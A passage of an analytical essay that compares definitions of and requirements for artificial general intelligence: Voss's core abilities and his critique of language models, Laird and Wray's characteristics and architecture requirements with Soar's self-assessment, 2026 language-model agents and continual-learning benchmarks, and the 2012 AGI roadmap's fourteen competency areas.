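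| Reasoning | Elaboration of the five abilities | Reason abstractly, plan and understand other minds; search for solutions | (none) |
| Attention | Essential, but on neither list | Focus on and select particular features | (none) |
| Memory | A coherent store | Short-term and long-term memory | (none) |

In 2023 Voss and Jovanović listed language and abstract reasoning as separate items, although Voss had expected them to grow out of the five abilities. He could still hold that they develop from simpler functions, since a finished AGI may have more abilities than it starts with. But he and Jovanović described their twelve items as "not exhaustive", so they no longer claimed that the list was sufficient. In 2026 Voss told Boom Room that his three items were cornerstones and that there were many others.

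The item on self-control stayed on Voss's list, but its meaning changed. In 2002 it covered adjustments such as changing a learning rate. In 2026 Voss described metacognition as thinking about one's own thinking, as when a speaker notices that an explanation was unclear and rephrases it, and he said that animals can hardly do this. He also said that animals cannot build abstractions on other abstractions, as people do to arrive at ideas such as honour or government. Two of his three essentials now distinguish people from animals, whereas his 2002 argument depended on the difference between them being small.

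In a second paper, *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), Voss and Jovanović wrote that a system must represent things as vectors of their measurable attributes, and that incremental learning requires a robust store of knowledge "such as an integrated, high-performance knowledge graph". A knowledge graph stores items and the relations between them as a network. Voss's current company, Aigo.ai, builds its systems on one. The paper also requires any workable design to include "cognitive emotions", such as surprise and confusion. It says that an AGI needs reasoning mechanisms in addition to everything on its list of learning requirements, whereas in 2002 Voss had thought that logic would follow from the foundational abilities.

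Voss also changed his definition. The website Globaia quotes him defining AGI as a computer system that "matches or exceeds" the real-time cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated human. A machine that learned as flexibly as a dog would not meet this definition, but it would have had some general intelligence under the earlier one, which allowed for degrees and ignored existing knowledge.

### What Voss says language models lack

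Large language models learn by adjusting billions of numerical weights to predict text, and developers normally freeze those weights before release. Voss and Jovanović thought it "extremely unlikely" that minor enhancements would turn such models into AGI. They said the models lacked real-time, lifelong learning, metacognition and robust reasoning. Their criticism of the models' reasoning is much less convincing now that language models solve research-level problems in mathematics.

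*Concepts is All You Need* added three objections to the way these models represent knowledge. Their vectors reflect which words occur together rather than the features of real things. Every vector has the same number of dimensions, whatever concept it represents. The vectors learned in training do not change while people use the model.

To support their case, Voss and Jovanović reported a test from August 2023. They gave 419 simple statements to Aigo's system and to two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, then asked 737 questions. Some statements corrected earlier ones. For example, they told the systems that Tina wants a dog and a cat, and later that she wants only a cat. Aigo's system scored 89 per cent, Claude 2 scored 35 and GPT-4 scored less than 1, which Voss and Jovanović describe as being unable to perform the test. They recommend that outsiders design such benchmarks, because developers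 tend to test what their system can do rather than what it should be able to do. Aigo designed and ran this test, so the same caution applies to it. The result is also weak evidence about the models of 2026.

Voss's objection to frozen weights is the most important one for his definition, and it has grown stronger since 2002. In a footnote to that year's essay, he described backpropagation as powerful but "not particularly amenable to incremental learning". In 2026 he told Boom Room that models which rely on backpropagation or reinforcement learning can never learn incrementally. He cited a review he had co-written of more than 200 papers, and he blamed catastrophic forgetting, in which new knowledge overwrites old. Anderson and Lebiere had also counted this problem against neural networks.

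One of two ways around frozen weights is for a system to store what it learns elsewhere, in its conversation history or in saved notes. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading labels, and is rewarded more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes false.

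To separate learning from prior ability, they ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, achieved a gain of 25.4 per cent across six subject areas, so it learned from experience but missed most of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often repeated early mistakes despite feedback, and that elaborate memory software did worse than simply keeping the history.

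The other way is to keep changing the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on sequences of changing tasks and facts. Online reinforcement learning, which updates a model as rewards come in, adapted best to new knowledge, although unreliable rewards disrupted it. That result is hard to reconcile with "never". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agrees with Voss that an intelligent system must keep learning, but he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by a modified form of backpropagation in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

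Voss's 2002 lists also may not require the weights to change. They require a coherent store of knowledge that the system keeps updating, relating new knowledge to what it already knows. A file of notes could qualify if the model used it well enough. The definition concerns what a system can learn, not where it keeps the results, even though Voss dismisses such additions as peripheral.

Voss now proposes a behavioural test in which an AGI should learn a new job as easily as a person does. A new call-centre worker reads the manuals, listens to some calls and starts answering, and knows when to ask a supervisor. *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark from October 2026, comes close to this test. It contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each made up of five successive assignments in which earlier experience helps with later ones. Seventeen combinations of language models and supporting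 software attempted the tasks with frozen weights, saving memories and skills as they went. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Some failures may reflect weak professional skills rather than weak learning, but on this evidence Voss was right that learning on the job remained a serious limitation, though he went too far in calling it impossible to overcome.

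He also has a commercial interest in the answer. Aigo spent years selling chatbots built on the rival approach, but by the time of the interview it had put that business on hold to concentrate on AGI, and Voss was looking for investors. His funding depends on investors believing that the limits of language models are permanent. He told Boom Room that the big laboratories ignore those limits because their next funding round depends on it.

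His own approach has not passed the test he sets for others either. The system described in *Concepts is All You Need* no longer accepted several kinds of sensory input and still lacked real-time concept formation and the ability to learn actions, so after twenty years it could not show whether the five abilities are enough. According to Voss, Aigo's commercial system automated 90 per cent of customer chats for the retailer 1-800-Flowers, but only after staff had entered business rules and other knowledge by hand, because it could not read the manuals and learn the job itself. Aigo has since removed the handcrafted knowledge and is teaching a new version in stages, starting with what a three-year-old knows. Voss expected it to reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months, if he could raise the money.

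## Laird and Wray's requirements for cognitive architectures, 2010

John Laird and Robert Wray presented their paper on requirements for cognitive architectures in March 2010 at AGI-10, a conference in Lugano. Like Voss, who took some of his requirements from the prototype he was building, they risked describing their own system instead of what every architecture needs. Laird had worked on the Soar architecture since the early 1980s, and Wray had helped him improve it. They tried to avoid this risk by starting with the world in which an agent has to act. They set out eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence, and from these they derived twelve requirements for an agent's architecture.

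Researchers at the time had no good way to compare architectures by running them. A cognitive architecture does nothing until somebody gives it knowledge, so an agent may perform well because of that knowledge rather than its architecture. Laird and colleagues had discussed this problem after their 2008 workshop. A US Air Force programme had tested four architectures on a few tasks in a single domain, and one lesson was that it is hard to control for what each team puts in. Laird and colleagues thought that comparing whole architectures by experiment was infeasible for the time being. Laird and Wray suggested that researchers might make more progress by stating their requirements openly than by comparing designs feature by feature.

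### The two lists

A robot that keeps house for a family can illustrate the eight characteristics.

- **C1. The environment is complex, with diverse, interacting objects.** Heat, a pan and oil affect one another, and a kitchen contains hundreds of such things.
- **C2. The environment is dynamic.** The soup boils over whether or not the robot is paying attention.
- **C3. Regularities that matter to the task exist at several time scales.** Milk boils in minutes, dinner is at seven, and the boiler needs a service every autumn.
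- **C4. Other agents affect performance.** Children leave toys on the stairs, and adults give instructions or help.
- **C5. Tasks can be complex, diverse and novel.** One day the family asks for a birthday party, which the robot has never organised.
- **C6. The interactions between agent, environment and tasks are complex and limited.** The robot cannot see into a closed cupboard or carry six plates at once.
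- **C7. The agent's computational resources are limited.** It cannot work through every possible plan.
- **C8. The agent's existence is long-term and continual.** It works for years, and nobody resets it between tasks.

Seven of the twelve requirements, R2 to R8, each specify a kind of knowledge that the architecture must be able to represent and use effectively.

- **R0. A fixed structure for all tasks.** The same memories and processes serve for cooking and for mending a bicycle.
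- **R1. Realise a symbol system.** The agent can build, store and interpret structures made of symbols.
- **R2. Modality-specific knowledge.** Some knowledge keeps the form of a particular sense, such as a mental image that the agent can rotate.
- **R3. Large bodies of diverse knowledge.** The agent can hold a great many facts, skills and memories and still find the one it needs.
- **R4. Knowledge at different levels of generality.** "Metal handles get hot" is general, while "the blue pan has a loose handle" applies to one object.
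- **R5. Diverse levels of knowledge.** The agent can act on complete knowledge of a familiar task and can also cope when it knows little about a new one.
- **R6. Beliefs independent of current perception.** It can believe that there is milk in the fridge while the door is shut.
- **R7. Rich, hierarchical control knowledge.** It knows how to break "make dinner" into smaller tasks and when to do each of them.
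- **R8. Metacognitive knowledge.** It knows something about its own knowledge and abilities.
- **R9. A spectrum of bounded and unbounded deliberation.** It can decide at once or think for as long as a problem needs.
- **R10. Diverse, comprehensive learning.** It can learn all the kinds of knowledge it uses, and in more than one way.
- **R11. Incremental, online learning.** It learns from experience as it arrives, while acting.

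When Adams and colleagues adopted the lists in 2012, they added openness to C2 and internal structure to the objects in C1, and they replaced R0 with the condition that new tasks should not require reprogramming.

Laird and Wray's requirements do not include language, creativity or analogy. In 2022 Laird said he had assumed that an agent could get such capabilities from knowledge, without special support in the architecture, and gave language in Soar agents as an example. Voss had also expected language to grow out of simpler abilities, but he wanted his system to learn it from a small starting set. Soar's researchers instead gave Rosie, their instructable agent, much of the knowledge it needed to follow an instructor.

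### Three derivations

Laird and Wray derive requirements by starting from a feature of the world and considering what would happen to an agent that lacked a certain capacity. If every such agent would fail, the architecture has to provide the capacity. They and their colleagues have argued for these steps in several papers, and three of the requirements show how much the method can establish.

R6 is the most straightforward. Because an agent's senses are limited (C6), it often cannot see what it needs to know about. In one of Laird's examples, a robot arm blocks the camera's view of a red object. An agent that believed only what its camera showed would conclude that the object had vanished. The Soar agent uses what it knows about space and the persistence of objects to keep a representation of the object in working memory. The robot could move its arm and look again, but it would have no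 reason to look unless it still represented the object. It is hard to imagine any design that avoids R6, and engineers can meet the requirement however they choose to store the beliefs.

R9 depends on three characteristics. In a changing environment (C2), a good decision can come too late. A robot that sees a glass rolling towards the edge of a table has perhaps half a second to act. With limited computation (C7), it cannot consider every response, so it needs a way of deciding that is sure to finish quickly. But a quick decision relies on existing knowledge, which the agent may lack for a novel task (C5). If the robot has to seat twelve guests at a table for eight, it will do better if it thinks for several minutes. Nobody can say in advance how much thinking a new task will need, so the architecture should not impose a limit.

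Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) argue in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* that an agent in an open world will face unfamiliar events however much it has learned, and will sometimes lack the time to assess them. To handle such cases, the agent must be able not only to vary how much it deliberates but also to recognise when it is in a situation its designers did not plan for.

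Soar uses one mechanism for both fast responses and open-ended reasoning. Its decision cycle meets the limit of about 50 milliseconds that Laird considers necessary for real-time behaviour. The same cycle handles the subproblems that arise when knowledge runs out, for as long as they take. Other architectures, such as MIDCA and Clarion, have separate modules for reasoning about reasoning. Using a single mechanism is customary in the Soar tradition, but C2, C5 and C7 do not favour it, and Laird and Wray left it out of the wording of R9.

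The derivation of R11 begins with the agent's long life (C8). An agent that works for years on novel tasks will need knowledge that its designers did not give it. They cannot supply all of it in advance, because some of it, such as the allergies of a child not yet born, does not exist when the agent starts work. The agent must therefore learn as it works. Laird, Wray and colleagues argued in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (2023) that it must also keep what it learns, since it is likely to return to the same tasks. Because its computation is limited (C7), it cannot go back over its whole past whenever something new happens, so it has to add new knowledge to old a little at a time.

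Researchers outside the Soar tradition have also connected limited resources with continual learning. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) discuss the "big world hypothesis" that the world is always bigger than the agent. In models that limit the agent relative to its environment, the solution is to keep adapting rather than settle on fixed behavior, so that the limited capacity always goes to what is most useful. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that the limits researchers impose can be ad hoc. Even so, their work supports R11 better than another architecture from Soar's own developers would.

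The word "online" is the weakest part of the derivation. In their 2023 proposal, Laird and colleagues imagined a robot that works eight hours a day and then, while inactive, replays the day's experiences to retrain a neural network. They compared this to the way people consolidate memories during sleep. A long-lived agent can evidently do some of its learning offline, but not all of it, because at noon it has to remember what someone told it at ten. R11 therefore applies to the agent as a whole, so one component may stay frozen all day if another is learning.

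### Does general intelligence need symbols?

Laird had accepted R1, and something close to R0, more than twenty years before he and Wray derived them from the characteristics of the world. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, wanted a single underlying structure that would let a system perform the full range of cognitive tasks. Murdock and Davies (2000), summarising the version published in 1987, list among its hypotheses that a general intelligence must be realised with a symbol system. Both requirements may still be right, but the derivation has to convince someone who does not already share Soar's premises.

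The best argument for R1 is that an agent needs to combine representations. Suppose a robot knows 100 household objects and ten spatial relations, such as "behind" and "on top of". There are 100 × 99 × 10 = 99,000 ways to place one object in relation to another. Nobody could teach the robot each of these separately, but if it can combine representations of objects and relations, it needs only 110 representations. Complex environments and novel tasks (C1 and C5) make such combinations unavoidable. Laird adds that symbols make reasoning more efficient and more general by leaving out the details of perception, and that they help an agent communicate with others (C4).

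This shows that an agent needs representations it can combine, but not that they must resemble Soar's, which are explicit structures that rules match exactly. A neural network might combine patterns of numbers just as systematically. Anderson and Lebiere had raised a similar objection to Newell's criterion about symbols. Soar itself is not purely symbolic. It uses numbers to guide memory retrieval, and it has a spatial-visual system because symbols alone lose details that an agent needs, for instance, to predict whether two moving objects will collide.

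R1 is also an unusually strong claim. Laird and colleagues noted after the 2008 workshop that researchers normally claim only that their design is one way to produce some behaviour. The symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976, was one of the few claims that a design feature is necessary. A single generally intelligent system without symbols would refute it.

Large language models are the obvious candidates for counterexamples to R1. They store their knowledge in numerical weights, yet they now solve research-level problems in mathematics, a highly symbolic subject. A defender of R1 could reply that these models are not generally intelligent. But in that case nobody has built an AGI with or without symbols, so existing machines provide little evidence for R1.

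A better defence is that a language model becomes part of a symbol system once it works as an agent, in which a program calls the model repeatedly, lets it act through software tools and feeds the results back to it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) compares the model in such an agent to the rules of a production system like Soar. A rule specifies one way to change a string of symbols, while a language model gives probabilities for many possible changes or additions to a text. The comparison fits Newell's idea of a symbol as a pattern that gives access to knowledge stored elsewhere. If an agent writes a file's name in its notes and uses it to open the file a day later, the name is a symbol in Newell's sense.

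R1 is well supported on this broad reading, and current agents meet it. If R1 instead requires the agent to think in explicit symbol structures throughout, the characteristics do not support it, and the success of neural networks is evidence against it.

### Necessary, not yet sufficient, and hard to extend

Laird and Wray offered the twelve requirements as necessary but not yet sufficient, but they also wrote that architectures meeting them "should support" human-level behaviour in an environment like the real world. The two statements are compatible if "support" means "make possible". An agent would still need the right knowledge, and there might be further requirements nobody had thought of.

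Whether the requirements are necessary also depends on the eight characteristics. An agent in a world that never changed would have no deadlines and would not need the fast end of R9. Someone could accept every derivation and still reject the list as a definition of AGI if they thought a machine could be generally intelligent without being able to cope with a world like ours.

To test the list, Laird and Wray proposed building agents and trying them on a variety of real-world tasks. One of the two challenges they saw was finding tasks in which all eight characteristics are active, since an agent can succeed without meeting a requirement that its task never calls on. Long-term existence is particularly hard to include. In an hour-long test, an agent that can't retain what it learns may do as well as one that can, and Laird and colleagues had already warned that trials lasting weeks or months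 are extremely difficult to run and interpret.

The other challenge was that a design might meet some requirements but be impossible to extend to the rest. Soar's episodic memory shows on a small scale how requirements can conflict. Soar saves space by recording only the changes between one episode and the next. Finding a recent episode always takes the same time, but finding an old one takes slightly longer as the memory grows, so the longer an agent runs and the more it remembers, the harder it is to retrieve old episodes in time to act. Soar's designers have kept the problem manageable with indexing, and an agent can also choose to record less.

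The conflict is more serious for the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Transformers acquire their enormous knowledge (R3) by training on a fixed body of data in bulk, often more than once. In 2023 Laird and colleagues considered training one continually on an agent's own experience, but called it an open question whether this would avoid catastrophic forgetting. If it did not, the model could gain R11 but lose R3, which would bring it no closer to meeting the list.

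Their proposal started with Soar and would add a transformer as another long-term memory, trained to predict what would change next in working memory. Soar already had online learning but lacked the broad, similarity-based prediction that transformers are good at. This extension was difficult too, because Soar's working memory is a graph in which many parts can change at once, whereas a standard transformer takes in a sequence. A single agent's experience might also provide too little data, since people need years of experience to learn complex skills.

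If the warning is right, the number of requirements a system meets is a poor measure of its progress towards AGI. An architecture that meets ten of the twelve may have to be rebuilt to meet the other two, while one that meets only six might be easy to extend.

### How Soar does on the list

Laird's 2022 assessment of Soar uses fifteen criteria instead of the twelve requirements, though many of the items correspond. Nine come from Newell's 1990 list, and Laird added the other six. He rated Soar "yes" on eight, meaning that Soar agents have the capability to a significant extent. He rated it "partial" on five, meaning that agents have shown the capability only in some respects, and "no" on two.

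Soar does best on knowledge and speed. Laird gave it a "yes" for symbols, for modality-specific representations and for diverse types and levels of knowledge, which together cover R1 to R5. Its memories have held tens of millions of items while the agent still reacted in real time. Laird also gave it a "yes" for adaptive behaviour because its agents can pursue several tasks at once and break them into subtasks, as R7 requires. On R0, every Soar agent uses the same architecture, and people who build agents never change the underlying code.

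Learning was rated only "partial". Soar has several mechanisms for incremental online learning (R11): it turns the results of deliberation into rules, adjusts its preferences through reward and records episodes. R10 is a bigger problem, because Soar has no built-in way to learn general facts, categories of things it perceives, or expectations about how its surroundings will change. Metacognition (R8) was also rated "partial", because Soar agents can reason about their own actions but need extra knowledge to reason about what they know. The two "no" ratings were for a sense of self and for common sense.

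Laird was grading his own system, but he gave reasons to think his grades were too generous. A few agents using a capability on a few tasks do not prove that it is broad enough for every task, and a harsher judge might change many of the "yes" ratings to "partial". After forty years of work on Soar, he wrote, it still felt as if essential elements were missing. Above all, Soar agents could not start with the architecture and some basic knowledge and become capable on their own. Rosie learned new tasks well when a person guided it closely, but it could not make much progress alone.

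Soar meets most of the twelve requirements at least in outline, yet no Soar agent is close to general intelligence. This is some evidence that meeting the requirements is not sufficient for it. Either the list omits something, as Laird and Wray assumed, or its items are so coarse that an architecture can satisfy them with a few demonstrations.

### Language-model agents in 2026

The table compares Soar with language-model agents of 2026. The Soar column shows Laird's ratings, adapted to the twelve requirements. "Added software" means programs around the model, such as a memory store.

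| Requirement | Soar, 2022 | Language-model agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| R0. Fixed structure | Met | Mostly met |
| R1. Symbol system | Met | Disputed; met on a broad reading |
| R2. Modality-specific knowledge | Met for vision | Met for images and sound |
| R3. Large, diverse knowledge | Met for quantity, but no common sense | Met |
| R4. Levels of generality | Met | Met, with errors |
| R5. Levels of knowledge | Met | Partly met |
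| R6. Beliefs beyond perception | Met in demonstrations | Met within a session; afterwards needs added software |
| R7. Hierarchical control | Met | Met with written plans or added software |
| R8. Metacognition | Partly met | Disputed |
| R9. Range of deliberation | Met | Met for long deliberation; doubtful for fast physical action |
| R10. Comprehensive learning | Partly met | Broad before release, narrow afterwards |
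| R11. Incremental online learning | Mechanisms present | Disputed; needs added software |

Soar's greatest weakness is its lack of general knowledge, which is the greatest strength of language models. Their vast knowledge includes much of the common sense that Soar lacks. In 2023, Laird and colleagues thought that a language model might even replace Soar's memory for facts. They also said that such models learn general structures that usually apply correctly to new cases, which is what R4 is for, but sometimes produce false statements instead.

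False statements are also the main reason to doubt that language models meet R5. When a Soar agent lacks the knowledge to choose an action, its decision procedure cannot finish, and the agent has to look for what is missing. A language model can always produce another word, even when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Developers can train it to express doubt or search for information, but it then has to detect the gap by itself.

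R0 looks like the clearest success. A user can give the same agent a legal question and then a programming task in ordinary language, without reprogramming it. However, *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues against looking for a single best agent design. It cites a long record in cognitive science and AI of particular methods suiting particular problems, and recommends that developers choose templates to fit the problem. If an engineer has to choose a different arrangement of models and memories for each kind of problem, the agents lack the fixed structure for all tasks that R0 requires. An agent that redesigned itself would also fail Laird and Wray's R0, but it would pass the 2012 version, which allows the agent to change its own structure.

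Much of what agents need for R6 and R7 comes from the software around the model. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) proposes twelve standard components for agents. A "Planner" breaks a high-level goal into steps, a "Selector" chooses and reorders goals as circumstances change, and a "Deliberator" picks the action at each step. A "Recorder" saves the agent's state so the agent can restore it later, and a "Retriever" finds relevant memories. These components resemble parts of Soar, although an engineer has to add them. An agent with added components can still qualify, because R0 to R11 apply to the whole architecture, which includes the software around the model. But the catalogue only proposes what agents should contain, so it is not evidence of how well they plan or remember.

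Language models can also answer at once or work through a problem at length first, which covers much of R9 for office work but not for tasks that need very fast reactions, such as catching a falling glass. Soar's inner loop takes less than a millisecond, and Laird and colleagues allowed for a transformer being orders of magnitude slower. In their design, the rest of Soar would keep running while the transformer finished. An agent without such a fast component could react only as quickly as its model.

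Metacognition remains unsettled for both kinds of system. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2025 proposal by Laird and three colleagues to add metacognition to the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract description of what Soar, ACT-R and similar architectures share, and another paper on the subject from 2026. Laird was thus still working out what an architecture needs to meet R8 sixteen years after the requirement was listed. Jones, Wray and Laird used the requirements method again in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (2026). They argued that when an AI system has to act but no available option satisfies all its rules, laws and goals, it cannot rely on its trained responses and has to construct options, evaluate them and justify its choice. A language model can write such a justification, but the text may not describe how the model reached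 its decision, so it is weak evidence of metacognitive knowledge.

### Can these agents learn while they work?

The dispute over R11 is partly about what counts as learning. Laird and colleagues considered three ways in which language models adapt after their main training, including in-context learning and fine-tuning. In-context learning adjusts a model to examples or instructions in the text it is processing. They found it odd to call this learning, because the effect disappears with the text. Fine-tuning retrains part of the model for a particular task. Its effects last longer, but it does not happen while the agent acts, and repeating it can destroy earlier knowledge.

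Laird and colleagues were more favourable to added memory. A 2023 system called the Generative Agent stored records of its experiences and later supplied the relevant ones to its language model. They accepted that this gave the system persistent learning and changed its behaviour, even though the model's weights stayed the same. By that standard, an agent of 2026 that keeps notes and uses them in later tasks has some incremental online learning. The benchmark results in the previous section show that this learning is still weak.

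Learning through notes is weak partly because some knowledge is hard to write down. An agent can note that a customer prefers to be contacted by email, but it would find it much harder to describe how to recognise a faulty engine by its sound, or how hard to grip a ripe tomato. People learn such things through practice and can rarely put them into words. R10 requires an architecture to learn all the kinds of knowledge it uses, so an agent that learns only through notes may meet R11 and still fail R10. Methods that keep updating a model's weights could in principle teach it the rest, if they avoid catastrophic forgetting.

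Laird and colleagues drew a related distinction between remembering particular experiences and generalising from them. An agent with a record of past episodes can look up what it promised someone in March. To predict what kind of promise it would make in a new situation, it has to combine many episodes, including some that seemed unrelated when they happened. A language-model agent can do this by rereading its notes, but only if the model can process all the relevant ones at once.

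## The AGI roadmap workshop's fourteen competency areas, 2009 to 2012

In October 2009, researchers met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to plan a route to AGI. In addition to Laird and Wray's list of what an agent's design must support, they wanted a list of what an agent should be able to do, whatever its design. They divided human competency into fourteen broad areas, from perception to simple arithmetic. Sam Adams of IBM Research and eleven co-authors published the areas in *AI Magazine* in 2012, with a revised version of Laird and Wray's requirements.

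### From Ann Arbor to Knoxville

John Laird and Pat Langley had already organised two workshops on evaluation, in Ann Arbor in October 2008 and in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2009. Laird and colleagues reported that participants at the first workshop discussed what researchers claim about human-level systems and how to check those claims, but chose not to propose particular tests. The participants expected shared tests and software to attract people who were interested in the subject but found it hard to enter.

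The idea of a roadmap came up in March 2009, at a workshop after that year's AGI conference. The *Conference Schedule* lists a talk by Itamar Arel on "pragmatic convergence" in AGI and a session on a roadmap later the same afternoon. Arel, who ran a machine-learning laboratory at the University of Tennessee, then organised the Knoxville meeting with Ben Goertzel.

*AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account published by the Foresight Institute, compares the project to a roadmap that nanotechnology researchers had recently published. The main difficulty for AGI was that nobody knew how intelligence works, "which pieces are essential and which ancillary", or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or many unrelated tricks. Listing the essential abilities would normally require knowing this, so the participants began with tasks that they thought a general intelligence could do and a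 hand-coded narrow program could not.

### Why rivals wanted a shared map

Adams and colleagues wrote that there were nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers in the field, and the twelve authors reflected that variety. Stuart Shapiro worked on knowledge representation and reasoning, and John Sowa had designed conceptual graphs, a diagrammatic language for logic. Arel worked on deep learning and reinforcement learning. Joscha Bach designed architectures with motivation and emotion, and Matthew Schlesinger was a psychologist who ran experiments with infants.

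Researchers with such different designs could each produce a convincing demonstration, but nobody could tell whose system was further along. Almost every project that gave its system a robotic or simulated body had done so in a way that other groups could not reproduce. The exception was RoboCup, a robot football competition in which some leagues gave all the teams the same hardware and let them change only the software. But football was too narrow to test general intelligence. Adams and colleagues thought that, apart from technical and theoretical problems, the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for comparing results.

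A technology roadmap usually runs from a known starting point to an agreed result, and the group had neither. For the result, they adopted a goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, who had argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted to achieve this with systems that can be taught any of thousands of jobs, rather than with a special-purpose program for each.

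Adams and colleagues took a newborn child as the starting point. They drew a chart with the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual development on one axis, from the infant's first movements to the adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other axis, based on Lev Vygotsky's work, covers social and cultural development. It runs from "internalization", in which a child's speech becomes silent thought, through learning with the help of more skilled people, to the use of cultural tools such as books and calculators. This axis is less convincing as a scale, because the paper introduces the three as concepts in Vygotsky's theory and then treats them as stages. A toddler learns with a parent's help long before all its speech has turned into thought.

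### The fourteen areas

The group could place milestones on the chart, but the chart did not specify which abilities to test, so they compiled the list of competency areas. The table shows a selection of the article's 73 sub-areas.

| Area | Some of its sub-areas |
|---|---|
| Perception | Vision, hearing, touch, smell, taste, sensing one's own body |
| Actuation | Physical skills, tool use, navigation |
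| Memory | Working, episodic, semantic, procedural |
| Learning | By imitation, reinforcement, dialogue, experiment, and from media such as books |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, abduction (inferring the best explanation), causal and physical reasoning |
| Planning | Tactical, strategic, physical, social |
| Attention | Visual, auditory, social |
| Motivation | Creating subgoals, deferring gratification, altruism |
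| Emotion | Perceiving, expressing, understanding and controlling emotion; sympathy, empathy |
| Modelling self and others | Self-awareness, theory of mind, self-control; sympathy, empathy |
| Social interaction | Communication, cooperation, competition, appropriate behaviour |
| Communication | Verbal, gestural, pictorial, musical; acquiring language |
| Building and creation | Constructing objects, forming new concepts, verbal invention, organising groups |
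| Quantitative | Counting, arithmetic with small numbers, comparing quantities, simple measurement |

This list covers social and emotional life much more than Newell's criteria or Laird and Wray's requirements do. It includes emotion and creativity, which Gelepithis had criticised Anderson and Lebiere for leaving out. Adams and colleagues did not derive any of the areas, though, while Laird and Wray could at least explain why a long-lived agent in a changing world must learn as it goes. Altruism and musical communication are on the 2012 list because people at the workshop thought of them as parts of human intelligence.

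The areas also overlap. Sympathy and empathy appear under both emotion and modelling self and others. Relationships appear under both social interaction and modelling self and others. Communication is its own area and also part of social interaction. Learning a language comes under communication, although it is also a kind of learning. Forming new concepts comes under building, next to making things out of objects.

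A five-year-old could manage most of the quantitative area, which contains no algebra, geometry or proof. That suits a roadmap that begins in infancy, but it is a very low standard for adult human intelligence. AI systems that now prove research-level theorems would get no more credit in this area than a system that could only count blocks and measure a table.

Overlap between areas does little harm if the list is only a source of ideas for tests, since at worst two tests cover the same thing. It matters more when areas are counted, as Adams and colleagues suggested. They proposed that good performance on tasks from half of the areas (seven of the fourteen), in several different settings, would justify a claim of very substantial progress, and that 90 per cent (thirteen) would mean the developers were "almost there". Under this method, a system that was good at empathy would earn credit in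 two areas, and counting blocks would weigh as much as all of reasoning.

The percentages are also hard to reconcile with Laird and Wray's warning that a design may be impossible to extend, a problem the 2012 article leaves to individual research groups. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that their approach could not rigorously measure the percentage of progress, but called the result a qualitative assessment that was better than none.

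### An open world and an agent that rebuilds itself

Adams and colleagues adopted Laird and Wray's eight characteristics and twelve requirements as "a convenient point of departure" and changed three of them.

They made the environment open as well as dynamic (C2). A closed world can change constantly without containing anything new. In an open world, the household robot from the previous section might know every appliance on the market and still have to cope with a homemade one that a visitor brings.

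They also required objects to be "richly structured" (C1), which calls for more complex and flexible representations. For example, in one of their sample tasks, a robot making coffee with incomplete equipment should know that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not. The robot could not work this out if it represented each pot as a single object with a name and a location, so it has to represent the parts and how they work together.

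The most significant change was to R0, which had required a fixed structure for all tasks. In the 2012 version, new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the agent. The agent may grow, and even change its structure dramatically, as long as it makes the changes itself.

This opened the list to researchers who expected intelligence to develop, as it does in a child, and had no reason to keep the structure fixed. It also made R0 easier to test. An examiner can set a new task and check whether an engineer intervenes to reprogram the agent, without having to inspect the design to find out whether its structure is fixed. The boundary is still unclear in some cases, such as when an engineer retrains a neural network on examples of the new task. The engineer has not rewritten the network's program, but the agent has not adapted by itself either.

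### Is it a definition?

The authors repeatedly played down the list of competencies, calling it rough, heuristic and intuitive. They wrote that cognitive science "does not give us adequate guidance" to produce anything close to a complete list. They said they were advocating "not any particular competency list" but the practice of exploring a wide range of competencies before choosing tests. Near the end, they wrote that most likely neither the competencies nor Laird and Wray's criteria are necessary or sufficient.

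By their own account, the list is probably not a strict definition, and it includes smell, which a general intelligence can do without.

The authors did write that, intuitively, a system must have certain competencies to be a full AGI. For example, they would be reluctant to call a successor to Watson human-level if it answered questions about known things far better than the original but could not form a new concept when a situation called for one. This view is compatible with their disclaimer if they thought that a correct list exists and that theirs was only a first guess at it.

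The fourteen areas are therefore better understood as a checklist for people who design tests, and it is unfair to criticise them as a failed definition of AGI. The article comes closest to a definition with Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work, which names no ability except learning. But a checklist can become a definition in use. Adams and colleagues said that a reasonable test suite for AGI must include tasks from every area. If a developer announced an AGI after its system passed such a suite, the fourteen areas would have set the standard, whether or not Adams and colleagues intended it.

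### Competencies without an order

Adams and colleagues considered specifying the order in which to build the competencies but decided against it, because schools of research disagreed about where to start. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics, which models robots' learning on that of infants, often assumed that a system should master perception and movement before language and inference. Researchers who used logic found it more natural to start with language and inference and add perception later. Any fixed order would have favoured one side and driven the other away.

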